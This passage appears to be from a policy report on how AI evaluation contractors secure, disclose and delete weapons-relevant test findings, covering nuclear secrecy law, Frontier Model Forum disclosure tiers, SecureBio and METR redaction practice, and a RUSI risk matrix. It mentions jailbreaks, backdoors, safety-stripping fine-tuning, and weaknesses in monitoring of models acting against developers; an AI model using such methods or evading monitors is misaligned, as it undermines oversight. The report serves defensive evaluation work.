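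A language model also combines public facts, and Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat its instructions for a nuclear bomb as Restricted Data. The regulations are less clear about when such instructions become classified. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the Department of Energy presumes that new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is classified until an official decides. But when someone generates information privately, without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice but need not give details, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*.

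A contractor's lawyers would probably advise it not to assume from this that its transcript isn't secret until the Secretary acts. Criminal penalties for sharing Restricted Data require an intent to injure the US or reason to believe that the data will be used that way, which should protect most honest testers. But Zhang and Henderson note that the 1979 judge seemed to infer the reason to believe from the danger of the information itself.

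A tester without a clearance often can't tell whether a model's answer about a warhead is correct, and a weapons scientist who can tell is not free to confirm it. Private applicants can request a permit for access to some Restricted Data, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires them to give detailed reasons for each category of Secret material they want to see. That would be a lot of work for a firm that runs one nuclear-related test among many.

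### How nuclear testing divides the work

Anthropic handled this problem by leaving the classified part of the testing to the government. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons, had been testing Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

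Anthropic later reported that NNSA staff had spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment. They then drew up a list of warning signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about reactors or medicine, and wrote it at a classification level that let Anthropic's team see it. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a filter. To test it, they used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, and NNSA checked whether the filter had labelled them correctly. In this test, the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms, but on real traffic it later flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East.

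Anthropic's engineers could build a useful defence without learning the secrets behind it, but they can't fully check it themselves and have to trust NNSA's judgement about what counts as dangerous. The arrangement also has no obvious role for a private testing contractor. In a 2024 document, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*, the president directed the Department of Energy to develop both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear risks. The unclassified tests would be easier to share with contractors. Zhang and Henderson warn that informal conversations with government may work for a few large developers, but smaller ones need a clear process for getting their models tested.

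### The dispute over clearance

The first objection to requiring clearances for testers is usually that they take too long. Outside tests before release tend to last days or weeks, and no public rule fixes their length. Even if a test lasts four weeks, which is generous, an average US Secret clearance takes about seven times as long, and a Top Secret clearance nearly nine times. A firm could clear its staff in advance, but it needs a sponsor first, and a firm that is hiring quickly will always have new staff waiting for clearance.

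Requiring clearances also shrinks the pool of experts. The US grants them only to citizens, with rare exceptions, and the UK's residence rules exclude many recent arrivals. An expert who moved to London last year would probably be ineligible for Developed Vetting (DV) until the mid-2030s, even if they were the best person to assess a model's knowledge of virology.

Requiring clearances could also weaken a testing firm's independence, because the firm would depend on the government to keep working and might hesitate to publish something the government dislikes. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported that CAISI's director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to Burns's ties to Anthropic. This makes the worry about political control of testing harder to dismiss, although it wasn't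 a clearance decision.

Defenders of vetting can reply that checks don't have to be the same for everyone. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, called for vetting researchers before they see certain parts of an AI system. It also cited a proposal from the research group GovAI for access tiers "based on trust". Governments already make such distinctions. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80% of US workers undergoing vetting can start their jobs after a preliminary decision, though the data is incomplete and starting a job doesn't necessarily mean seeing secrets. Within the US Department of War, someone who already has the right vetting can move to a new organisation in about two days.

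The reply is convincing for most testing. Someone who measures the length of coding tasks a model can finish doesn't need the same checks as someone who collects its best advice on nerve agents. But the vetting tiers should depend on the subject being tested and the model's safeguards as well as the access level, since even AL1 includes helpful-only models.

The middle tier is the most difficult. A private firm can call referees and, where the law allows, check criminal and credit records, but it can't search MI5's files. Its checks are therefore weakest against a foreign intelligence service, which can give its recruit a clean record and good references. Governments could sponsor clearances for a few people at each firm that handles the worst findings. This would restore some of the dependence that critics dislike, but only for those people, and it seems justified for biological and chemical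 work.

### What vetting can't catch

Even a full clearance is a judgement about a person's past. According to the UK guide, it doesn't guarantee future reliability, and someone who passes in 2026 may have gambling debts by 2029. The US now runs automated checks on people after they get their clearances, and ClearanceJobs reports about 984,000 industry enrolments. A small private firm can ask its staff to report changes in their lives, but it relies on them to do so. Vetting also can't determine how people will use their access, a problem relevant to the contractor employee in the Mythos Preview case.

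Vetting also does little to prevent honest mistakes. A loyal employee with no debts can still paste a key into the wrong file, leave a laptop on a train or fall for a convincing email. Even DV clearance for the whole team at Irregular would not have prevented the mistake that gave its exercise internet access.

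## Published guidance on storing and disclosing weapons-relevant findings

An honest, vetted employee can still lose a laptop, and the harm depends on what was on it. A testing contractor therefore needs rules about which results it keeps, where it keeps them, who may read them, what it publishes and when it deletes the rest.

Four published guides cover parts of the storage and disclosure of weapons-relevant findings. The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 *Issue Brief* gives its member companies' preliminary thinking on what a report about biological tests should contain. SecureBio's 2026 principles describe how that contractor handles its own results. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government evaluators. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* gives the rules of a group in which evaluators from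 China, the EU, the UK and the US compare methods. NTI, a US nonprofit, runs the group with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

All four guides are voluntary. They cover disclosure in far more detail than storage, and none mentions encryption, time limits for keeping transcripts, or ways to destroy them.

In the earlier example, a thief took a laptop from an employee of a ten-person firm in Berlin. Suppose that a few weeks earlier, one of the firm's virologists was testing a helpful-only version of the developer's unreleased model. The virologist described a laboratory procedure that kept failing and asked why. The model gave a correct answer that would help someone make a virus spread more easily, so the firm now has a hazardous finding to protect.

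### The test run

The firm could have avoided some of the risk by using a proxy task, which needs similar skills to a dangerous task but involves something safer, such as a harmless organism. A leaked answer to a proxy task does less damage, but success on a proxy task is weaker evidence of dangerous capability, because a model that can fix the harmless procedure might fail at the dangerous one. NTI's group plans to study how well proxy tasks measure the skills evaluators want to test. None of the four guides includes criteria for deciding when a proxy is good enough.

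Once the model answers, the testing software saves the prompt and the answer in a transcript. A backup system may copy the transcript overnight, and the virologist might paste the answer into a message to a colleague. The developer's servers may hold another copy, unless the developer has agreed not to log the test. It would make sense for the firm to flag the answer the same day, while it still knows where all the copies are, but the guides have no rule on this.

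### Storage

A sensible next step is to store the dangerous transcript separately from the harmless ones. Most of a firm's staff need ordinary test results for their work, and if all the transcripts are in one folder, they can also read about the virus. The guides don't discuss separate storage inside a firm, but they do discuss who outside it should receive dangerous material, and a firm could apply the same criteria to its own staff. The AAIMES Network would allow evaluators to share weapons-related test questions only in limited cases, after careful vetting, with people who need them for a legitimate purpose. The Frontier Model Forum would limit details of a model's weaknesses to people who need them to make a decision.

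In a firm of ten, perhaps two or three people would pass either test. The firm could list them by name and block everyone else, much as UK AISI does. This is easier in a small firm because the list is short and everyone knows who is on it. But the only people available to run the system may be the ones whose access it is supposed to limit.

The firm would have to look elsewhere for guidance on encryption, and the EU Code's call for "appropriate" security won't help it much. Encrypting the disk would probably have made the theft in Berlin harmless, as long as the laptop was switched off and the password wasn't kept with it. Disk encryption would not protect a transcript on a server that outsiders can reach because of a fault in its settings. METR (2026) disclosed that in May 2026 attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried to get internal data through an endpoint (an address where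 a server accepts requests) that METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it still treated the attempt as a near miss and increased its spending on security.

The guides also contain little on how to transmit findings. The AAIMES Network suggests that evaluators could "securely" transmit records of jailbreak methods to the developer or to a government institute, but it does not describe a secure method. A large developer can set up a protected channel and tell its contractors to use it. A contractor that works for several developers may have to use a different channel for each, which makes mistakes more likely.

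### Analysis

Someone has to decide whether the model's answer is right. If the first virologist isn't sure, the firm needs a second expert, who then also knows the answer. Many firms use another AI model to grade answers because it is faster and cheaper than an expert. The AAIMES Network warns that such a grader can make systematic mistakes and recommends that people spot-check its work. Spot-checking should make grading more accurate, but it also exposes the answers to more people. If the grading model runs on another company's servers, the firm also sends that company a method for making a virus more contagious. The network's post doesn't address where the grader should run.

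After the experts have marked the answers, most of the remaining work needs only the marks. The network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of scores one would expect on other sets of similar questions) of 74% to 89%. An analyst can calculate that interval from a list of right and wrong answers without reading any virology. The firm could put the marks in an ordinary spreadsheet, with a reference number for each transcript, and leave the transcripts where they are.

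This doesn't work for every kind of analysis. To judge whether an answer would help a real attacker, someone has to read it and think about what the attacker would do next. The resulting memo may be more dangerous than the transcript, since it explains why the answer matters and which step the answer makes easier. The firm should protect the memo at least as well as the transcript.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

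The Forum's brief is the most detailed of the four guides on what to report. It aims to limit information hazards and "attention hazards", where a report gives someone the idea of misusing AI in a way they hadn't considered. It sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers and recommends wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it won't create either hazard. Eight of the 18 kinds may change tier depending on the results.

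| Tier | Who may see it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; field of biology; outline of the methods; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; limitations; full methods and results for public benchmarks |
| 2. Trusted networks | For example, government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and key suppliers | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed interpretation of the results\*; outline of any techniques that improved the model's performance\* |
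| 3. Private | Those responsible for dealing with the risk, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific weaknesses in a model\*; training data; private datasets |

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. When the possible harm is very large, the Forum recommends keeping full threat models mostly private, even within a trusted network.

The brief has no separate category for a model's raw output, although much of the danger lies there. The answer in Berlin fits best in Tier 3, because the Forum counts a tendency to produce hazardous information as a weakness in the model. The firm would give the developer the prompt, the answer and the exact version of the model. It could tell a trusted network that an unnamed model had a weakness of this general kind. It could report publicly that virologists had tested the model on laboratory troubleshooting,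 how experienced they were, and whether the overall risk was medium, high or critical. It could also publish a sample question with the name of the virus removed, if the rest was harmless.

Some items change tier because a fact can be harmless or dangerous depending on the test result. Readers normally need to know which model an evaluator tested. But if the test found that the model readily helps with a biological attack and has poor safeguards, an attacker could learn from the name which model to use, so the Forum would withhold it. Elsewhere, the brief favours naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. An evaluator that finds a serious weakness in a public model could therefore cite the brief either for naming the model or for withholding its name.

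The Forum also reports that some experts think evaluators should disclose more when they conclude that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability. Such a finding involves less sensitive information, and outsiders have more reason to check it, because a mistake could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, evaluators may publish little beyond the overall level of risk.

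The brief doesn't discuss how this could reveal which models are dangerous. If a contractor publishes twenty pages about each safe model and one paragraph about a dangerous one, anyone can tell which is which by the length of the report. Using the same short public format every time would prevent this, but the public would then learn less about the safe models.

Experts also disagreed about whether to publish the techniques that evaluators use to get the best performance out of a model, such as extra training or better tools. Many favored publishing them, since a test score means little without them. The Forum put the techniques in Tier 2 because there was no consensus, and suggested that evaluators could at least publish how many hours they had spent.

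### The 12-month delay

The Forum would let details of a model's weakness spread beyond Tier 3 once the developer has fixed it or after a preset time, such as 12 months. It doesn't explain why it chose 12 months as the example. Details of an unfixed weakness could therefore spread once that time had passed. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum recommends not publishing findings that point to an exploitable weakness until someone has fixed it. The two passages are compatible if the wider sharing is limited to trusted networks, but the Forum doesn't specify this.

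Delaying disclosure works much better for jailbreaks, which a developer can block, than for the biological information the model gave in Berlin, which will still work in a laboratory a year later. The firm should treat the prompt that got past the model's defences and the biological information it produced as separate findings, and release only the prompt, once the developer has fixed the problem.

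The Forum called the tiers preliminary and expected to revise them as models and research on hazards advanced. In August 2026 its page still described them as preliminary and listed no revision.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules on redaction

The Forum's members are developers, so its tiers reflect the views of the companies whose models are tested. Evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a membership body. SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published an account of how it applies the standard under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information.

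Most of SecureBio's guidance concerns its independence. SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on its results, and it discloses whether a developer paid for the work. It chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports. It states which model versions it had access to, for how long, and whether more access might have changed its view of the risk.

Under its rules on sensitive information, SecureBio withholds material that is protected intellectual property or an information hazard. To identify information hazards, it checks whether the material falls within the "BioTIER refusal set", consults people from universities, civil society and governments, or does both. The name suggests a list of biological requests that a model should refuse. A fixed list prevents SecureBio from quietly changing its standard to suit a client, but a new model might produce something dangerous that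 nobody thought to list. Consultation can catch that, but it also means describing the finding to more people, and SecureBio doesn't explain how it protects the material during consultation.

Developers see a SecureBio report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove, but they have no authority to redact results to hide poor performance. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. This helps readers tell whether the missing text is a detail that probably doesn't matter to most people, such as the name of a virus, or the main reason for calling a model safe.

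A developer and a contractor could still disagree about what counts as business information. For example, a filter might fail because of a design that is a trade secret, and the public would want to know about the failure. SecureBio could report the failure without describing the design, but readers would then find it harder to judge whether other models have the same fault.

SecureBio also has rules for protecting its test questions. It keeps some tasks, called a holdout set, entirely to itself. If a model does much better on the other tasks than on the holdout set, the developer may have trained it on leaked questions. SecureBio gives developers overall scores, not results for each task, and doesn't share answer keys for its private tests. It also adds "canary strings", unusual pieces of text that it can search for later to check whether a file has leaked. Canaries can't prevent a leak,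 and they reveal one only if the leaked copy turns up somewhere searchable, so they would miss a leak to a weapons programme, which wouldn't post its copy online.

### Reporting enough, and sharing with other evaluators

A report can also leave out so much that nobody can use it. STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is meant to prevent this by helping outsiders tell whether a report has enough detail for them to judge how rigorous the tests were. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and it includes examples of good reporting and a three-page template. STREAM applies to the reports that developers publish about their models, but a contractor could use the template to check whether its own report still has enough detail after redaction.

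The AAIMES Network also treats openness as the default. It recommends publishing how evaluators wrote and checked dangerous test questions, with made-up examples where possible. It divides readers into the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need full details to fix a problem. This is close to the Forum's scheme, although the network doesn't assign particular kinds of information to each group. UK AISI described what to share as an open question in a summary of discussions among evaluators.

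NTI's group has the strictest rules of the four. Participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and must keep their analysis of methods high-level. They may not share exact prompts, jailbreaks, weaknesses of particular models, biological protocols, or help with troubleshooting those protocols. They also may not share confidential data, even with names removed. The group doesn't publish its membership list, and it meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

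The firm in Berlin therefore couldn't mention its virology answer at a meeting of the group, even in outline, although the Forum's second tier might allow an outline within a trusted network. The group's stricter approach makes sense because evaluators from China and the US attend the same meetings, and its ban on exchanging non-public "technical data or technology" uses terms from US export law.

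The strict rules make it harder to settle disagreements. Two evaluators may get different scores for the same model because one set its reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max", and the group notes that reports don't always include this setting. The group can recommend that everyone publish the setting in future, but it can't ask the two evaluators to compare their unpublished settings during a meeting. It accepts slower progress so that it holds no secrets that could leak, and some members probably couldn't take part otherwise.

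### Whether outsiders can check a redacted report

Redaction protects dangerous information, but it can also hide weak evidence. An example from outside biology is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes was low. The three reviewers, from METR, worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

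METR still thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples of what its monitors missed, since those examples would help anyone who wanted to evade monitoring. But the redaction made the monitoring look better than it was to anyone who read only the public report.

The public found out because Anthropic let METR publish its view. The terms of that review allowed Anthropic to redact any part of it or stop its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. The terms were different by November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether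 any findings depended on the redacted information. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

| Publication | What the developer could do to the text | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's public reports | Identify confidential business information for removal, but not hide poor results | Whether they materially affect the conclusions |
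| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic made none |
| METR, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | All those important to METR's conclusions |

A short statement about redactions can cover several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens by stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information from any of the four was important to METR's conclusions. This lets readers know whether they are missing something that matters without revealing the companies' secrets, though readers still have to take METR's word for it.

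In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that readers should have to take as little as possible on trust. They generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but in Cotra's view they should be able to read the evidence and decide difficult scientific questions for themselves, rather than rely on the evaluator's judgement. Cotra works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, about the risk of losing control of AI.

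Cotra gave several reasons for publishing the evidence. Companies find it legally and socially hard to share details privately with competitors, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Outside scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from fast AI development, so they may strike a different balance between safety and speed. Publishing the evidence also lets people evaluate the evaluators. If a contractor reports only a verdict, it is very hard to tell whether it did a good job or was just friendly to the company. This applies especially to small, little-known contractors, because they can't rely on a reputation.

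Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic prefers to give a few evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. A team from METR has started to receive access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

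Anthropic's two reasons deserve different weight. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold a method for spreading a virus. Commercial sensitivity gives the company a reason to want secrecy, but secrecy for commercial reasons doesn't protect the public, and readers can't tell which reason explains a redaction. Evaluators could label each redaction "hazard" or "business". SecureBio already distinguishes between the two in its rules for what to remove, so adding the label would take little extra work.

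The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property, and notes that METR's own report on a security incident at Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code. They disagree even less about biology. Publishing the answer from Berlin would endanger people and help very few of them check the firm's work, since most readers couldn't tell whether the answer was correct. A second evaluator with the right expertise could, but it would need access to the transcript, which two small organisations would then have to keep safe.

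The argument for openness is stronger for evidence about monitoring, because a developer could publish how often its monitors failed and how serious the failures were without describing how to repeat them. In October, that might have given the public roughly the same picture METR had.

### How much a leaked finding would help an attacker

None of the four guides cites a study that measured how much a leaked finding helps someone who wants to cause harm, and their rules rest on expert judgement. Such measurements would make the questions above easier to settle.

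The closest research this guidance discusses is the uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without access to an AI model. A leak differs because someone with a stolen transcript has only the answers to another person's questions and can't ask the model follow-up questions when something goes wrong. But a virologist has already picked good questions, and the firm's notes may show which answers are right, so an amateur might get more from 20 checked pages than from a week with the model.

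Researchers could test this by giving one group a transcript about a harmless procedure and another group only public sources, then comparing their laboratory results. The study would need enough people to detect a realistic difference, and its results might not apply to a more dangerous procedure.

For now, the best guide is probably the reasoning that NTI's group applies to AI capabilities. A capability adds to biological risk if it removes an obstacle that was stopping someone or makes the resulting harm worse. By the same logic, a leaked list of facts about a virus may add little risk if the thief has no laboratory, materials or practical skill. A leaked explanation of why a procedure fails could add more, because failed procedures can stop people who have the equipment but not the experience. The answer in Berlin is the more dangerous kind. A contractor with limited time should therefore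 give correct troubleshooting advice more protection than textbook knowledge, even if both appear in the same transcript.

A leaked answer can also lose value over time, because the contractor's copy is no longer much of a secret once anyone can download a model that gives the same advice.

### Deletion

Deleted transcripts can't leak, so a firm with weak security has good reason to delete its most hazardous findings quickly. Neither the four guides nor the contract clauses OpenAI has published set a deadline for deletion.

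There are also reasons to wait before deleting records. SecureBio promises to publish corrections if it finds mistakes in its reports, and mistakes would be difficult to find without the original records. A developer might dispute a result months later. If someone carries out an attack, investigators may want to know whether the method matches something a model once produced. If a contractor deletes everything on the day it publishes, nobody can check its conclusions, however carefully it described its redactions.

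As a compromise, the firm could keep the marks and a general description, and give the only full transcript to an organisation with better security. The developer is the obvious candidate, but it would then hold the evidence for findings that may embarrass it. A government evaluator such as UK AISI has less of a conflict of interest and could draw on government security experts, if it were willing to do the work.

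Whoever keeps the transcript needs a date for reviewing it and someone responsible for destroying it. After the file is deleted from one computer, copies may remain in backups, in the grading model's logs and on other people's machines. If the firm encrypted the transcript with its own key from the start, destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. The firm would still have to track down anything pasted into an email.

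## Expert threat models and technical designs for controlling access

Developers can decide how much material a contractor receives, and some ways of running a test leave the contractor with much less that could leak or need deleting. The most detailed public attempt to match types of access with risks is a May 2026 study from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank.

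### The RUSI taskforce

Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff from AI developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. Google supported the project, though the paper states that it doesn't necessarily represent Google's views. The paper covers private evaluators of closed models and focuses on what people do, whether maliciously or by mistake. It mostly excludes cases where a model breaks out of a test by itself.

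The study names seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** someone gets a working copy, either by taking the weights or by training another model on a large number of outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone changes the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour (a backdoor).
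- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without changing the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive information gets out through an error.
- **Credential compromise:** someone obtains a tester's login.
- **Access persistence:** a tester's access stays open after the test should have ended.

Weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real harm, has its own column in the study's matrix, although it counts as an outcome of the others. The rows are types of access. The summary gives six types and a later chapter seven, but the matrix has eight because it separates training data from evaluation results.

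Each cell has a severity rating of HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW. HIGH means the access is a primary route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. MEDIUM means the access helps noticeably but isn't the main route, and LOW means it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings draw on academic research, public incidents and the workshops, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

The name "severity" is slightly misleading, because the ratings don't measure how likely an attack is or how many people it would hurt. A type of access could be rated HIGH for an attack that would only embarrass a developer and LOW for one that could kill thousands.

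### Write access and evaluation results

Write access lets a tester change the model, for example by fine-tuning it or altering its safety controls. Evaluation results include test scores, reports and known weaknesses.

| Risk | Write access to model internals | Evaluation data and results |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | MEDIUM: copying weights with the safety training removed | Not applicable |
| Capability reconstruction | Not applicable | MEDIUM: results show what the model can do and where development is heading |
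| Model manipulation | HIGH: poisoning, backdoors, removal of safety controls | LOW: same reason as above |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | HIGH: fine-tuning can strip out safety features | MEDIUM: results reveal known weaknesses and defences |
| Weaponisation | HIGH: an attacker can trigger a planted backdoor | LOW: threat models could help an attacker choose targets |
| Accidental exposure | MEDIUM: experimental changes can have unintended effects | HIGH: sensitive findings and methods get out |
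| Credential compromise | MEDIUM: a stolen login can lead to wider access | MEDIUM: someone steals logins to the evaluation systems |
| Access persistence | HIGH: unauthorised changes can continue | Not applicable |

Hurel and colleagues consider write access the riskiest type. A manipulated model affects everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas a jailbreak ends with the session. The risk is lower if the tester works on a separate copy that the developer hosts and deletes after the test, because the changes never reach customers.

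They rate evaluation results and ordinary queries as the two least risky types overall. That makes sense if the main worry is the model, because nobody can alter a model by reading its test scores, and a report on its weaknesses is a poor substitute for its weights. But they don't explain how they combined the columns into an overall judgement, and one HIGH among several low ratings is easy to overlook.

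Results are especially easy to expose by accident because testers have to copy and share them. A contractor with only a login to the model may have hundreds of files of results, so this HIGH rating probably matters more for a small firm than most of the ratings for write access.

### Where weapons-relevant transcripts fit

The LOW rating for weaponisation looks wrong for the transcript in Berlin that explained how to fix a failing virus procedure. The only reason given in that cell is that threat models could help an attacker choose targets. The study defines weaponisation as applying a model's capabilities to cause harm, which suggests an attacker who is using the model. Someone with a stolen transcript doesn't need the model, because the transcript already contains the fix.

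The row also seems mainly to cover information that passes from the developer to the tester, such as the developer's own test results. A contractor's transcripts come from its queries, which the matrix rates in a different row. In that row, weaponisation is MEDIUM, partly because of documents about dangerous capabilities, but accidental exposure is LOW. The Berlin transcript could go in either row, but neither combines a high chance of accidental exposure with contents that could help someone make a weapon.

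The matrix also has no separate row for helpful-only models. A refusal from the public version and a correct answer from the helpful-only version both count as query outputs, although only the second would be dangerous if it leaked.

Hurel and colleagues warn that an attacker could build on evaluation data even where it is less sensitive than training data. A contractor could use the matrix to decide who gets which access, but it shouldn't use the LOW rating to decide how to store its transcripts. It could instead rate each transcript by its contents, for instance with the Frontier Model Forum's tiers.

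### One engagement from start to finish

The study also lists controls for most of the risks and marks each group D, for the developer, or J, for joint responsibility. Arranged in the order a contractor would meet them, the main ones look like this:

| Stage | Control | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Before access | Assessment of the contractor's security, staff screening, contract terms on breach notice and data destruction | Joint |
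| Setting up accounts | Multifactor login, hardware security keys, least privilege, automatic expiry | Developer |
| During the test | Session logs and their review, monitoring for unusual activity | Joint |
| During the test | Review of query patterns | Developer |
| After a dangerous finding | Report to the developer within a set number of hours | Joint |
| After a security incident | Notice to the other party | Joint |
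| Exit | Termination checklist, search for dormant accounts, data destruction | Joint |

Suppose the developer had applied these controls to the ten-person firm in Berlin for a test running from Monday 16 November to Friday 11 December. The test would last 20 business days, which is enough for most tests under the EU Code.

The developer starts by assessing the firm's security. The study proposes making this assessment mandatory but doesn't set a passing standard, so the developer could send a two-page questionnaire or demand an audit the firm can't afford. The developer and the firm also agree which staff need screening and what the contract requires if something goes wrong.

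Next, the developer creates the accounts. Least privilege might mean that four of the ten staff get logins, and that only the two biologists and one cyber specialist can reach the helpful-only version. Each of the four gets a hardware security key, a small device they plug in or tap to log in. If someone tricks the virologist into typing a password on a fake page, the attacker still can't log in without the device. The device doesn't protect the API keys in the testing software, so those keys should expire quickly and, where possible, work only from the firm's own network.

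During the test, both sides review session logs, which could conflict with the EU Code's protection for testers' prompts. A reasonable compromise is to log who connected, from where, when and how many requests they sent, but not the text of the requests. That should be enough to notice a login from another country at 3 a.m., but it won't show that an authorised tester is asking for help with a real attack.

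Hurel and colleagues propose a contractual duty to tell the developer about "dual-use" capabilities, those with both peaceful and harmful uses, within a set number of hours of discovering them. Unlike breach notification, this duty applies even when nobody has lost anything. They leave the number blank and don't define when discovery happens. If the period starts when the model gives the virologist the correct answer about the virus on 18 November, the virologist may have to report it before anyone has checked whether it is right. If the period starts after a second expert confirms the answer, the firm could take weeks to report it.

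The firm could solve this by reporting twice. It would first tell the developer, within, say, 24 hours, that it might have a serious biological finding, without including the method. It would then send the details through a protected channel once the second expert had read the transcript. A single short deadline might lead someone to put the whole answer in a hurried email. The study pairs the reporting duty with liability waivers or safe-harbour terms for good-faith research, so testers have less reason to fear reporting what they got the model to do.

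On 7 December, the thief takes the laptop. The employee's login won't expire automatically for another four days, so the firm has to cancel it. The 300 transcripts are a bigger problem. A "no-export environment", another control on the developer's side, would have let testers read the outputs on the developer's system without downloading them, so the laptop would have held no transcripts. But the firm would have had to analyse its results where the developer might be able to watch.

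The accounts expire on 11 December. Both sides go through a termination checklist and look for forgotten accounts, such as one a tester created for an overnight script. The firm then destroys the data the contract covers, except what both sides have agreed to keep for corrections.

The list of controls has some surprising gaps. It has no row for model manipulation, even though that risk is part of the reason write access gets its highest ratings. The list includes fine-tuning in an isolated environment, but under jailbreaks. It mentions how evaluators should store transcripts only under model theft, which implies that the main danger is a competitor training on them. According to the summary, some duties belong to evaluators alone, but every group of controls is assigned either to the developer or to both parties. When two parties share a duty and one of them has only ten staff, the contract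 should specify who does the work and who pays.

### Testing without holding the model

Developers guard weights closely, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* notes that a developer may withhold them even from some of its own staff. There are three main ways to test a model without receiving a copy.

**Developer-hosted queries** use ordinary API access, with the model on the developer's servers. They can also support deeper tests. For example, the contractor might request a change to some of the model's internal states and get back the effect on the output. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access.

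Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, ranked threats to remote testing by how capable an attacker must be and how much the threat depends on malicious intent. An API key posted publicly by accident ranks lowest on both scales. A state that breaks into the evaluation systems to steal weights ranks highest on both, as does an attacker who infers secrets from power use or timing. A malicious contractor ranks low on capability but highest on intent. A small firm can do a lot to guard against accidentally posted keys, but very little to stop a state.

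**Supervised rooms.** The contractor can instead test the model in a room that the developer supervises. The developer screens the testers, escorts them to the room and gives them a computer that it controls and monitors. Testers' own devices stay off the wireless network, and the developer can check any notes before the testers leave. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this with the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger, where a separate team reads confidential files but takes no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. The developer can also divide the material among several auditors so that each knows less, but they may then miss a weakness that shows up only when someone reads two files together.

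Finance and other industries use such rooms routinely. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site testing for security but call it "currently unfeasible" as a general system, because states might see foreign inspectors as spies and no international body exists to send them. Voluntary visits avoid that problem, and Anthropic has begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. A supervised room protects transcripts well because they never leave the building, but it doesn't protect the contractor's questions, which testers type into the developer's computer. Testers can also remember what they read. The Berlin firm would also have to send people to California for a month.

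**Trusted execution environments.** A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is hardware that shields a computation from everyone else, including whoever owns the machine. It can also prove which software it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two parties who won't show each other their secrets can use one for a test:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates, so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
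2. The developer or the contractor rents the hardware and starts the enclave. Its only special power is to switch the enclave off.
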